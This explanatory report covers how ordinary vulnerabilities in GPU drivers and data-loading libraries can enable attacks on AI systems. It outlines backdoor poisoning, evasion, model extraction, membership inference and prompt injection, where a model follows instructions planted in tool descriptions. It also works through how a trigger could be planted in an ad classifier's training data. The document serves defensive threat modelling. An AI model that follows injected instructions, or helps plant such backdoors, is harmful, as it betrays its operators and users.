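# Whether an ordinary hardware or software vulnerability can enable an attack on an AI system, and why defenders find it hard to tell

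## Machine-learning assets, ordinary vulnerabilities and AI-specific attacks

Artificial-intelligence (AI) models run on commercial processors and graphics chips (GPUs) under ordinary operating systems, and they depend on drivers, libraries and cloud services that have the same kinds of security flaws as any other software. When someone reports a flaw in a GPU driver or a data-loading library, the security team behind an AI product has to work out what an attacker could do with it. The flaw may only allow ordinary attacks, such as crashing a machine or reading its files, or it may let someone steal the model, poison its training data or steer its answers.

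Defenders usually have little information about whether a flaw could enable an attack on an AI system. NVIDIA's *CVE-2026-24190* (2026) describes a flaw in the company's display driver that affects product lines from gaming cards to data-centre GPUs. A user of the machine could gain improper access to GPU resources, and NVIDIA lists the possible results as denial of service, escalation of privileges, information disclosure, data tampering and code execution. NVIDIA's *CVE-2026-24156* (2026) concerns DALI, a library that loads and prepares data for machine learning, and lists only code execution as a consequence. Neither entry mentions models or training data. A second DALI flaw followed in June. The entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24180* (2026), includes "data tampering" among the effects but does not specify which data, the detail a defender would most like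 to have because DALI feeds examples to models.

### How the security world labels a flaw

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one publicly disclosed vulnerability. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, the catalogue holds exactly one record for each vulnerability, so that people in different companies can be sure they are discussing the same issue. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistake instead of individual cases. It defines a weakness as a condition in a software, firmware, hardware or service component that can, in certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. NVIDIA files the driver flaw under CWE-862, missing authorization, which means the driver fails to check whether users have permission to do what they request. The first DALI flaw is a CWE-502, which means the library rebuilds program objects from untrusted data.

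The third label is a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), where 7.0 to 8.9 counts as high. The driver flaw scores 7.8 and both DALI flaws score 7.3. According to NVIDIA's two records, an attacker must already have local access and low-level privileges, and exploiting the DALI flaws also requires another user to take some action. Updated drivers fix the driver flaw, and DALI 2.0 fixes the DALI flaws.

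A high score is easy to misread because, as the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) warns, "CVSS is not a measure of risk". The base score covers only a flaw's innate characteristics, not its effect on a particular organisation (NVD, *Vulnerability Metrics*). Vendors also often score flaws in their own products, as NVIDIA does. NIST (2026), the US standards institute that runs the database, announced in April that it would no longer routinely add a second score where the submitter had already supplied one, after yearly submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. All three labels were developed around ordinary computing, and *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) found no widely accepted standard for classifying the weaknesses of AI itself.

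### One model from data to deployment

In conventional programming, a developer writes the rules that turn an input into an output, whereas in machine learning an algorithm infers the rules from data and the developer shapes them only indirectly, by changing what goes into the process. A defender therefore has more to protect in a machine-learning system than in a conventional program. An AI asset here means anything in a machine-learning system that an attacker may want to read, change or block. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, sort these assets into eight types.

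Machine-learning assets sit on very different machines at different times. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes the computing cluster used to develop Tucano 2, a set of Portuguese language models. The developers mainly used servers without GPUs, some with four terabytes of memory each, to filter their text, remove duplicates and cut it into the short units that a language model processes. They used NVIDIA A40 GPUs to train the models that helped to filter the text and to generate synthetic text. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a data pipeline that ran on Spark and Ray, two general-purpose frameworks for spreading work over many computers, with raw text and intermediate files kept in several storage systems. None of this is specific to AI, and a bank or a retailer could have the same flaw in Spark or in a file server.

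At this stage, the attacker could reach the dataset, the settings that control its selection and processing, and the rules and results of quality checks. Most programs here exist to modify data, so an attacker who takes over one can usually modify data too, and the change carries through to every later step. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that validation is an exception, because it loads the dataset but doesn't need to write it back. An intruder confined to the validation process could still falsify the results and so lead the developers to alter the dataset themselves.

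The next step is training, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to reduce a measure of error. Weights are the learned numbers that determine what the model computes; a large language model has billions of them. The Tucano developers did their main training run on a separate group of servers with four A100 GPUs each. These GPUs are accelerators, processors that carry out many arithmetic operations in parallel. The training software combines widely used frameworks with custom code. *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model, used the PyTorch framework with specialised GPU programs and a routine that saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state, while training continues. Each checkpoint is another copy of the weights to guard. This software also has known flaws. *Cascade* (2026) assembled 100 CVEs from AI frameworks, packages and libraries, including TensorFlow and scikit-learn.

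During training, the data and the weights are in the same place as the gradients (the computed adjustments to the weights), training settings and test results. The training process must write to the weights but only needs to read the dataset. Giving it read-only access to the dataset removes one way for an intruder to tamper permanently.

A model in service performs inference, which means applying its fixed weights to new inputs. People who download an open model such as Tucano 2 run inference on their own machines. They choose their own inference server (the program that accepts requests and returns answers) and perhaps a gateway that routes requests to several models. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes much of this software as young, fast-changing and reachable over a network. If the operator leaves an inference server without authentication, a stranger can use up expensive GPU time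 and copy or poison models. The assets at this stage are the weights, users' inputs, the model's outputs and the monitoring data. The training data files are normally absent, although the weights retain parts of the data. Inference does not write the weights back to storage, so corruption in a running copy does not ordinarily reach the stored copy.

### Where the hardware is the weak point

An accelerator usually receives its work from a host processor that runs an ordinary operating system. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2024) observe in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* that an attacker who gains administrator rights on the host may be able to read the data it sends to the accelerator, without any sophisticated attack on the accelerator itself. An ordinary operating-system bug that grants these rights may therefore expose more than an elaborate attack on the chip would.

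Many AI systems also run on shared, or multi-tenant, hardware. Cloud providers run several customers' work on the same machines to keep them busy, so a model may share a machine with customers its owner doesn't know. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on systems that combine several models, includes these customers among the parties a model's owner has reason to distrust.

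Sharing matters especially for two kinds of hardware weakness. A side channel is information that leaks from how a computation runs, such as its timing or power use, rather than from its output. Fault injection means causing a hardware error that changes stored data or a computation. Lee and colleagues cite demonstrations in which attackers worked remotely, through power-monitoring software or through circuits on a chip they shared with the victim, although both kinds of attack once seemed to require physical access to the device. They also warn that these weaknesses arise from the hardware's physical properties, so a designer cannot simply remove them as a programmer removes a bug.

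An attacker can typically use a side channel to infer something about an asset without seeing it, and a fault to alter an asset with limited control over its new contents. This difference matters because attacks on AI vary widely in how much access they need.

### Five attacks that work through the model

An AI-specific attack exploits how a model learns or computes. An intruder who breaks into a storage server and copies a model's weights has stolen an AI asset, but the attack is not AI-specific. The standard reference on AI-specific attacks is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy compiled for NIST. It covers dozens of variants, and most of what a defender needs to recognise falls into five families.

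In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the model learns something wrong. A backdoor is a poisoning attack that makes the model behave normally until an input contains a trigger pattern, and then give the answer the attacker chose. The attacker therefore usually needs access to both the training data and the later inputs. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe an attack on an image filter that blocks extremist advertisements. The attacker gets pictures containing the trigger into the training set with the label "benign", then buys advertising space and puts the same trigger on a forbidden advertisement. The attacker must be able to add to the training data but doesn't need to read the rest of it. The attacker must also be able to submit an advertisement, because planting the trigger achieves nothing on its own.

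In an evasion attack, the attacker slightly changes an input, without touching training, so that the model gets it wrong even though a person would see little difference. *AVISE* (2026) gives the standard example of a stop sign that a vision model takes for a speed-limit sign, and adds that a small printed sticker can be enough to fool a classifier. The attacker must be able to change inputs. Reading the weights is optional but makes the attack stronger. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker is well informed about the model, and black-box when the attacker can do little more than send queries. A flaw that exposes the weights moves an attacker from black-box towards white-box.

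In model extraction, an attacker sends many queries to a model and uses the answers to learn about its architecture or approximate its weights. The attacker must be able to choose the inputs and see the outputs, preferably with extra detail such as confidence scores, but does not need access to the machine that holds the weights.

Membership inference is a privacy attack that also works against a deployed model. The attacker tries to find out whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in the training set. Query access can be enough, because a model retains traces of its training examples and may respond to them differently from other examples. The attacker does not need to change anything or see the dataset.

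In a prompt injection attack on a language model, the attacker places instructions in the text that the model receives, and the model follows them instead of those from its operator or user. The attacker only needs to add something to the input and does not need to see the rest. In one route that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe, the malicious text is in the description of a software tool, which the system automatically adds to the user's request. *OllamaDrama* (2026) reports that the security non-profit OWASP still lists prompt injection among the most critical risks to deployed models in its 2026 list.

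What counts as one of these attacks is not quite settled. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists eleven attack types, including Rowhammer, a fault that flips bits in memory chips. A more useful test for a defender is whether the flaw would exist even if no AI ran on the machine. Rowhammer would, so it is a conventional vulnerability regardless of what it might do to a model's weights. The flaws in the GPU driver and in DALI are conventional for the same reason.

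### Two directions of influence

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues make the same distinction between conventional vulnerabilities and what they call AI-based ones, but stress that the two are often connected. A conventional flaw can enable an AI-specific attack. In their example, a code-injection bug lets an attacker manipulate a model's input, which makes prompt injection possible against other users and other AI agents.

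The DALI flaws could be used in a similar way. One way to plant a backdoor, according to the same paper, is to compromise a library that modifies training examples just before they reach the model. Developers rarely store the modified copies, because they would take up enormous space, so nobody reviews them and the attacker need not disguise the trigger. An attacker who can run code inside a data-loading library might be able to do this at a company that trains models with it. A company that uses DALI only to prepare pictures for a model already in service would have no training run to poison, though users' pictures might be at risk. The CVE number and the score of 7.3 would be the same for both companies.

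An attack on a model can also help an attacker compromise the ordinary software around it. Companies increasingly let language models run commands, call other programs and read private files. An attacker who hijacks such a model by prompt injection gains some use of those permissions, which can turn a modest breach into a serious one. Banerjee and colleagues describe a sequence that starts with the model, passes through ordinary software and hardware, and returns to the model. A prompt injection triggers a bug in a software library, the bug causes repeated access to memory next to the model's weights, and Rowhammer flips bits in the weights, after which the model gives wrong answers. They present the sequence as an illustration of how layers can combine and do not claim to have carried it out from end to end.

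Many guides and catalogues exist, but they give security teams limited help in tracing how an ordinary flaw can lead to an attack on the model. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that many AI systems are open to attacks on the underlying platform, but leave those attacks to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues judge that companies' existing security processes, which protect against conventional flaws, need to be extended before they can help anyone reason about how an adversary might influence a model.

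## Why a vulnerability report or an attack catalogue does not give the answer

A defender who wants to know whether a flaw threatens a model can start from the flaw and work out what an attacker might do with it, or start from a known AI attack and work out which flaws it would need. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, all at Intel, think neither route is quick. They write that defenders "cannot quickly determine" whether a known vulnerability could be a step in an attack on AI, and that this is particularly hard when the vulnerability is a conventional one. They are arguing for their own method, and they support the claim by describing how the analysis works, without having timed anyone doing it.

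A vulnerability report does not give the answer partly because its writers cannot know how each customer uses the product. NVIDIA knows what its driver does, but not whether a given customer keeps model weights, patients' scans or a video game in the GPU's memory, so the customer has to supply that information.

An older debate concerned flaws in the models themselves. In *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021), Jonathan Spring and colleagues at CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, considered what would happen if flaws in learning algorithms and trained models received CVE numbers. They thought the numbers might at least get academic researchers and the people who run AI systems talking to each other. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security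 and Emerging Technology (CSET), Micah Musser, Andrew Lohn and colleagues favoured extending existing security processes to AI flaws, but warned that many such flaws do not fit the usual pattern of finding a bug and patching it. A conventional flaw, such as a driver bug, does fit that pattern and gets a CVE number and a patch, but its effect on the model remains an open question.

### Scattered systems, chained flaws and borrowed models

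Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give three reasons the question is hard. The first is that an AI system is spread over many separate infrastructures, each with its own hardware and software. Their example is a data pipeline that begins at a camera. Suppose a company trains an image classifier on pictures from its own roadside cameras. Each camera stores its pictures locally for a while, then sends them to a central server, where other programs select, process and label them.

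An attacker can interfere at every step from the camera to deployment, with different results. Someone who puts an object in front of the lens can alter the pictures only a little, because later steps will filter and process them. A flaw in the camera's driver may allow limited changes to what the camera records. Disabling the camera withholds data but does not alter it. An attacker might also change pictures in local storage or intercept them on the way to the server. Training, validation and deployment add more machines, and often more companies, because specialists increasingly do the validation with their own tools and infrastructure.

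Suppose someone reports a flaw in the camera driver. The engineer who maintains the cameras can see from the report that an attacker could alter some images. Whether this affects a model depends on what happens to the images several machines later, which the engineer may not know.

The second reason is that a flaw's effect depends on what an attacker can combine it with. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give the example of encrypted personal data in storage, which a thief can read only with both the encrypted files and the key. Suppose the roadside company encrypts its pictures too. A flaw in the file server then exposes only encrypted files. A side channel in the encryption software may let an attacker reconstruct the key, but the key is useless without the files. An analyst who looks at either flaw alone could reasonably conclude that the training data is safe, yet an attacker who exploits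 both can read all of it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues acknowledge that even this example is simplified, because the thief must also get into the system and carry the data out.

Vulnerability records do not help much because, by design, each one covers a single flaw. The number of possible combinations grows quickly. A system with 100 known flaws has 9,900 ordered pairs and 970,200 ordered sequences of three. Almost all of these are useless to an attacker, such as a bug in a billing page followed by a bug in a camera. But somebody has to know enough about the flaws at both ends of a sequence to dismiss it, and those flaws may be in different layers of the system and on different teams' lists.

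The third reason is that companies rarely build a whole AI system themselves. They use datasets, pre-trained models and software libraries from producers whose systems they cannot inspect. Suppose the roadside company starts from a vision model that another firm trained, and then someone reports a flaw in DALI, the data-loading library described earlier. The company can update its own copy, but it usually cannot find out whether the other firm was running a vulnerable copy when it trained the model, or whether anyone exploited the flaw. If someone planted a backdoor during training, updating DALI now at either firm does not remove it from the model's weights.

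Public datasets have the same problem. An attacker can add a trigger pattern to ordinary-looking examples in a dataset, and any developer who trains a model on it may end up with a backdoored model even if their own machines have no flaws. However, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note that research on such attacks often assumes the attacker hosts the dataset, and that the attacker must get the intended victim to use it.

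If a defender assumes the worst about everything that comes from outside, a model from a large, well-studied producer looks as dangerous as one from an anonymous account, and the defender has no basis for choosing between them. According to the paper, defenders lack a clear way to state how far they trust such an asset and why. It proposes writing these assumptions down in the same terms as known flaws, so that defenders can compare both with what an attack requires.

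### Working down from an attack

Defenders can also start from a list of attacks instead of from the flaw. The best-known list for AI is ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, which the US non-profit MITRE maintains. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's much larger catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general, and has the same structure. A tactic is an attacker's goal at some stage, such as getting into a system or taking data out of it. A technique is a way to achieve that goal, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique. ATLAS also contains case studies of attacks and a list of mitigations.

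Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call the usual way of applying such a catalogue top-down analysis. The defender picks one attack and works down from it to the product. To use a backdoor in the roadside classifier, for example, the attacker has to get access to something that feeds the training set, add the trigger to some of the pictures, wait for the company to train on them, and later show the trigger to a camera. The defender asks where in the product each step could happen. Someone could alter the pictures in the camera, in its local storage, on the way to the server, on the server itself, or in a library that modifies images just before training. For each place, the defender then looks for flaws that would permit the change. The attack is in scope if the attacker has at least one way to carry out each step. Otherwise it fails, at least until someone finds a new flaw.

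This approach is thorough, and it suits a team that worries about one attack in particular, but the work done for one attack may help little with the next. Suppose the defender turns to membership inference, where the relevant steps are sending queries to the finished model and reading its answers. The defender now has to search the inference server, the gateway and the logs, and the notes about cameras are almost no help. The defender also has to reconsider a flaw that leaks the model's confidence scores, having rightly set it aside when thinking about backdoors. In the worst case, the defender has to check the whole list of known flaws again for each step of each new attack. With 200 flaws and an attack of five steps, that means 1,000 comparisons, and 20 such attacks mean 20,000.

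A defender who starts from a goal instead of an attack still has this problem. To stop anyone manipulating the model's output, the defender must first collect every technique that could lead to it, and those techniques can be used at stages from data collection to deployment. Top-down analysis is also a poor fit for a new CVE, because the defender starts with one flaw and needs to know which of many attacks it might complete.

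A well-organised team would not start from nothing each time, because many attacks begin in similar ways, and notes on how an intruder might get into the file server should be useful for several of them. The Intel paper says that the context of one attack "often cannot be reused" for another, which implies that it sometimes can, but the paper does not measure how often. The top-down approach also requires the defender to see into every part of the pipeline, including the parts that belong to other companies, and good notes cannot provide that visibility.

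The catalogue keeps growing. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), ATLAS had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025, or 112 entries in all. By August 2026 EC-Council, a security training organisation, put the number of techniques at 170, presumably including sub-techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reported that ATLAS had switched to monthly releases. A defender who works strictly from the top down would have new analysis to do every month, even when the product had not changed.

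Other lists of attacks have the same orientation. Hamin (2026), in a draft NIST taxonomy also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, sorts attacks by the life-cycle stage they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This is closer to what a defender needs because it describes what the attacker must be able to do, but the defender still has to work out which flaws would make that possible.

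### The hardware specialist and the AI specialist

The knowledge needed to answer the question is usually split between specialists in different fields. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues use fault injection as their example. A hardware security specialist can examine a fault and say that an attacker could use it to temporarily change a model's weights during inference, but may not know which attacks on AI this makes possible. An AI security specialist knows that altered weights can make a classifier give wrong answers, but may be unable to judge whether a particular fault can reach the weights, how many bits it changes, or whether the change survives a restart.

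In the autumn of 2026, the news article *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reported that an attacker who compromised any one of the hardware components behind an AI system might be able to change the model's weights. On the same day, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) reported that hacked hardware could make chatbots give users faulty and dangerous answers. The first article describes a change to an asset and the second an effect on users, but knowing that both are possible is not enough to show that one would lead to the other. Scrambling weights at random may only produce gibberish, which operators would probably notice, while producing a particular dangerous answer requires much finer control.

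The people who train a model are seldom the people who run its servers, and neither group normally maintains the drivers. In many companies, a vulnerability report about a GPU driver goes to the infrastructure team, which assesses it as it would for any other server.

Security specialists already describe flaws by what they let an attacker read or change. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues ask them to do the same for weights and training data and to leave the list of AI attacks to somebody else, without expecting hardware engineers to become AI security experts. For example, a hardware specialist can write "An attacker can make temporary changes to the weights during inference", and an AI specialist can use that description. The wording must be precise, because if the hardware specialist leaves out "temporary", the AI specialist may worry about permanent corruption of the stored model.

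### Hardware in ATLAS and ATT&CK

A catalogue could close some of this gap by explaining what hardware flaws do to models, but the current ones do little of this. MITRE's *Hardware*, an ATLAS entry listed as a sub-technique of AI supply-chain compromise, defines the sub-technique as disrupting or manipulating the hardware supply chain. It adds that models often run on specialised devices such as GPUs but may also run on ordinary processors. The definition does not distinguish between a chip that leaks weights, one that corrupts them and one that fails. The parent entry, MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Compromise*, treats hardware as one way to gain initial access, alongside data, software and the model itself. It also warns that the attacker will sometimes need a second point of access to complete the attack, which returns the defender to the chaining problem of having to find that second point.

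ATT&CK treats hardware similarly. MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2020), last revised in 2025, covers attackers who tamper with hardware or firmware before the customer receives it. It recommends secure boot, integrity checks and physical inspection. These defences make sense against a doctored server, but inspection finds nothing in a genuine memory chip that has a known fault, because nobody has tampered with it.

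Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, names GPU memory exploits, server firmware bypasses and counterfeit chips as reasons why AI security can no longer cover only software. Counterfeit chips fit the supply-chain entries in both catalogues well, but a memory exploit against a genuine GPU does not, because the attack happens long after delivery and the customer received the hardware they ordered.

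ATT&CK v20, the current version, came out on 13 October 2026 and has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques among the additions, and Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* marks direct and indirect prompt injection as new. So the general catalogue now includes attacks that work through a model. The hardware-related entries in Rees's list are the familiar ones: devices that an intruder attaches to a system, supply-chain compromise, and tampering with the code that runs before the operating system starts. ATT&CK also has an entry for exploiting a flaw to gain higher privileges, and the NVIDIA driver flaw would fit there. A defender can learn from that entry that attackers exploit such flaws, but not whether this one gives access to weights.

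ATLAS has grown mostly to cover language models and agents (models that take actions on their own). All 15 techniques and sub-techniques that MITRE added in September 2025 concern agents, language models or AI services. Cunningham and Dotter describe the same emphasis in a later project with 16 companies, which contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. The project's first rehearsed attacks included prompt injection against company chatbots. This priority is sensible given how companies are using AI, but it leaves the hardware entry about as general as before.

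A third MITRE catalogue, D3FEND, lists defences. It links attacks to defences through "artifacts", the files, processes, devices and other objects that an attack touches and a defence protects, so an attack with no artifacts is not linked to any defence. D3FEND listed no artifacts for the ATLAS hardware entry on 24 August 2026, and none for the parent entry on 22 September. As of 30 November, MITRE's *D3FEND UI Change Log* (2026) showed only one release of the underlying data after 24 August. That release, on 31 August, dealt largely with space systems and, according to its notes, added no artifacts for ATLAS hardware. The hardware entry therefore almost certainly still had none at the end of November.

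This gap is not limited to hardware. MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull*, in which attackers win users with an honest AI component and then push a malicious update, has no linked artifacts either. D3FEND added ATLAS techniques in December 2025 and updated them in July 2026, but linking them to artifacts is a separate task. The July release did link many techniques against industrial control systems to artifacts, so the work is feasible.

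### What catalogues know that a list of effects does not

Supporters of the catalogues can fairly reply that a list of what each flaw could do to a model doesn't show what attackers actually do. One can imagine a way for nearly any serious flaw in a training server to lead to a poisoned model, and a security team that treated all of them as equally urgent would get little done. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations". Version 20 added campaigns including attacks on US water utilities and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. A defender who sees a technique in ATT&CK therefore has reason to think that somebody will try it again.

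The reply is weaker for ATLAS, because ATLAS also includes attacks that nobody has seen outside a laboratory. Since September 2025, MITRE has graded each technique by the evidence behind it. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic AI system, and "realized" means a real attacker has used it in an incident. Users can filter the catalogue by grade to set priorities, but a defender who looks only at realized techniques will miss attacks that have so far appeared only in academic papers, where much of the work on hardware faults in models began. An absence of recorded incidents is also weak evidence where few operators would notice one, as when a few changed bits cause a wrong answer that looks much like an ordinary model error.

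Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues would keep the attack catalogues. They write that top-down and asset-level analysis are "not mutually exclusive", and that defenders will gain most from using both where top-down analysis is feasible. They would like ATLAS to state, for each attack, which assets the attacker must reach and how much access the attack requires. They also suggest that makers of processors, GPUs and cloud services describe their products' security guarantees in the same terms. A customer whose driver has a newly reported flaw could then look up whether that driver protects the weights, and which attacks need access to them.

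## How asset-level analysis links a vulnerability to an attack

Asset-level analysis starts from a vulnerability and works up to the attacks it could support. One specialist lists the access to AI assets that each vulnerability gives, and another lists the access that each attack needs. Comparing the two lists shows which attacks are possible. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel set out the method step by step and call it a bottom-up approach.

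Suppose a company uses an image classifier to keep extremist advertisements off a website. The company started with another firm's model and trained it further on its own pictures. During this training, a data-augmentation library makes cropped, rotated or recoloured copies of the pictures to add variety. Anyone with an account can upload an advertisement. The company learns of a flaw in the library that lets an attacker run code. It wants to know whether someone could use the flaw to plant a backdoor that makes the classifier approve any forbidden advertisement carrying the attacker's trigger pattern.

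### The eight asset types

Both specialists must use the same terms for their lists to match, so the Intel method sorts everything an attacker might want in an AI system into eight types.

| Asset type | Examples |
|---|---|
| Inputs | A user's picture or prompt, descriptions of software tools, the results those tools return |
| Outputs | Classifications, generated text, error messages, requests to other programs |
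| Output details or explanations | Confidence scores, runner-up classifications, the sources behind an answer |
| Datasets | Training examples, validation examples, documents a language model can look up |
| Model parameters | Weights, updates to the weights, activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes for one input) |
| Validation or monitoring criteria | The standards a model has to meet |
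| Validation or monitoring results | Test statistics, recommended actions |
| Hyperparameters (settings that developers choose) | Model architecture, learning rate, rules for selecting and transforming data |

The table omits graphics chips, drivers and file servers because they matter here only as routes to an asset. The advertising company has to work out which of the eight asset types pass through its augmentation library, rather than how valuable the library is. The training dataset passes through it, as do the hyperparameters that control cropping and rotation. In a system with several models, the output of one is often the input of another, so an attacker who can change a language model's answer can also change the input to the safety filter behind it.

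Adam Shostack, who wrote the textbook *Threat Modeling*, thinks the word "asset" does more harm than good in this kind of work. In *Assets, Again*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he says people use it to mean things they want to protect, things attackers care about, or stepping stones. He criticises a plan that counted infrastructure, software and protocols as assets, and would rather start by asking "what are we working on?" A fixed list of eight asset types avoids much of this trouble if people keep to it, but Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues depart from it in one of their case studies by listing a debugging protocol as an asset.

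### Nine capabilities

A capability is the degree to which an attacker can read, change or block a particular asset. Security teams commonly record whether a flaw compromises an asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The Intel method divides these further, into four capabilities for reading, four for writing and one for withholding. This detail helps because people can have unusual kinds of access to AI assets. If the advertising company retrains its classifier on customers' uploads, it would be misleading to say that every customer has "write access" to the training set, because customers can add pictures but cannot open, edit or delete those already in it.

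Six of the nine bear on the advertising company's question.

| Capability | What the attacker can do | What comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Make arbitrary changes | Rewrite the asset freely | The ability to make limited changes |
| Make limited changes | Alter the asset within some limit, such as staying unnoticed by reviewers | Usually, the ability to read what they alter; for a backdoor, as good as contributing |
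| Contribute | Add new material | No access to the existing material |
| Influence | Push the asset in some direction by acting on something else | No direct access |
| Inspect | Read the asset itself | The ability to inspect it indirectly |
| Indirectly inspect | Learn about the asset from its effects, such as timing or a model's answers | No direct access |

The last column saves work because the analyst records only the strongest capability that a flaw provides, and the comparison with attacks accounts for the weaker ones. For example, a flaw that allows arbitrary changes to an asset is enough for an attack that needs only limited changes.

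Whether the ability to change an asset implies the ability to read it depends on the asset. An attacker who pastes a trigger onto existing pictures can normally read those pictures, so Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues treat reading as implicit in that capability. But an attacker can use Rowhammer, a memory fault, to flip bits in a model's weights without learning what the weights are. An analyst who assumed that the ability to change an asset always includes the ability to read it would wrongly list model theft among the dangers.

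An attacker can also turn a weaker capability into a stronger one. For example, an attacker who reconstructs an encryption key from a side channel goes from indirect inspection of the key to inspection.

### From a part to the whole, and from data to model

An attacker's capability over part of an asset usually gives them a weaker capability over the whole. For example, a language model's input may consist of a user's question, retrieved documents and several tool descriptions. Someone who writes one of those descriptions has complete control over its text but only contributes to the input. Similarly, if the advertising company buys pictures from 50 suppliers, an intruder at one supplier can alter that supplier's pictures at will but make only limited changes to the training set.

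Similarly, an attacker who could rewrite every training picture would influence the model's weights but could not choose them one by one, because the training algorithm computes them. Read access also becomes weaker between the model and the training data. In membership inference, someone who can query the model inspects the dataset indirectly, without being able to open it.

These distinctions stop an analyst from copying a label from one asset to the next. If the company recorded the augmentation flaw as allowing "arbitrary changes" to the weights, it would wrongly conclude that the attacker could set any weight to any value, and would consider attacks that need such precision. Although the attacker has less control over the weights than over the augmented pictures, the effect on the weights may last longer. The changes to the pictures disappear when the program discards those copies, but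 the resulting backdoor stays in the weights.

### Building the adversary footprint

The adversary footprint is the list of all capabilities that attackers could gain over a system's AI assets. The company builds it stage by stage, from data collection through training to deployment. At each stage, it lists the asset types present and uses its existing security analysis to find where someone could get at them. For each of these places, it records the capability an attacker could gain, who could gain it (such as an insider or a remote user) and any constraints.

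The advertising company then adds its consumed assets, which are datasets, models and other AI components from outside producers whose systems it cannot inspect. Its only consumed asset is the model it started from. The company writes down what it assumes attackers may have done to that model before delivery, and why. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest three grounds for limiting such assumptions: records of where the asset came from and how it was made, the producer's reputation, and facts about the asset itself, such as years of outside research on a widely used model.

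Part of the company's footprint might look like this:

| Asset | Capability | Who could have it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Training dataset | Make arbitrary changes | Someone who exploits the augmentation flaw, temporarily, during training |
| Inference inputs | Make limited changes | Any advertiser, once the classifier is in service |
| Weights of the outside firm's model | Influence | Anyone whose pictures the outside firm collected, before delivery |

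The second line does not depend on any vulnerability, because advertisers are supposed to upload pictures. A team that listed only its CVEs would omit this line and might conclude that nobody could activate a backdoor.

The third line is an assumption, and the outside producer's reputation would be a poor reason to remove it. A large producer probably guards its servers better than an anonymous account does, but both may train on the same public pictures. The assumption can be reused for several products because it concerns how the producer made the model, which is the same whoever uses it. Another team that adopts the model can reuse the line after checking that the reasons for it still hold, but would have to assess separately what it means for its own product.

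### Breaking an attack into requirements

The other list describes attacks. An attack requirement is the weakest capability over a particular asset that an attack needs to work. For a backdoor in the advertising filter, the attacker must be able to contribute to the training dataset and to make limited changes to inference inputs, so that the trigger can be added to a forbidden advertisement.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues compared four ways of getting a trigger into a training set to find the minimum access to training data an attacker needs. An attacker can publish a dataset that already contains the trigger and get the victim to use it. An intruder can add the trigger to pictures during collection or in storage. In both cases the attacker makes only limited changes, because people may review the pictures and notice the trigger. Someone who controls an augmentation library can make arbitrary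 changes, because nobody reviews the augmented copies. An attacker can also submit harmless-looking pictures to a company that gathers training data from the public. This attack can work even though the attacker has no access to the company's machines and cannot see or alter anyone else's pictures, so the minimum requirement is the ability to contribute training data.

The list should include only the minimum capabilities an attacker needs for a backdoor, even though stronger ones make more powerful backdoors possible. If it required the ability to make limited changes to existing pictures, an analyst would wrongly rule out a backdoor at a company whose only exposure was its public upload form.

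The requirements do not depend on any one product, so a specialist can write them once for many companies. Matching them against a footprint is then mechanical. An attack with a set of requirements R is in scope for a system with footprint F if

∀r ∈ R, ∃c ∈ F: c ≥ r

An attack is in scope if, for every requirement, the footprint contains at least one capability that concerns the same asset and is at least as strong. If any requirement has no match, the attack is out of scope, and the defender records which requirement failed. When somebody publishes a new attack, the defender breaks it into requirements and runs the same comparison without analyzing the product again. After matching, the defender's final step is to choose mitigations.

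### The augmentation flaw

The advertising company can now compare the two lists. The augmentation flaw allows arbitrary changes to training data, which is more access than the backdoor requires, since the attacker only needs to contribute data. Ordinary advertisers control what is in their own pictures, so they can add a trigger. Both requirements are met, so the backdoor is in scope.

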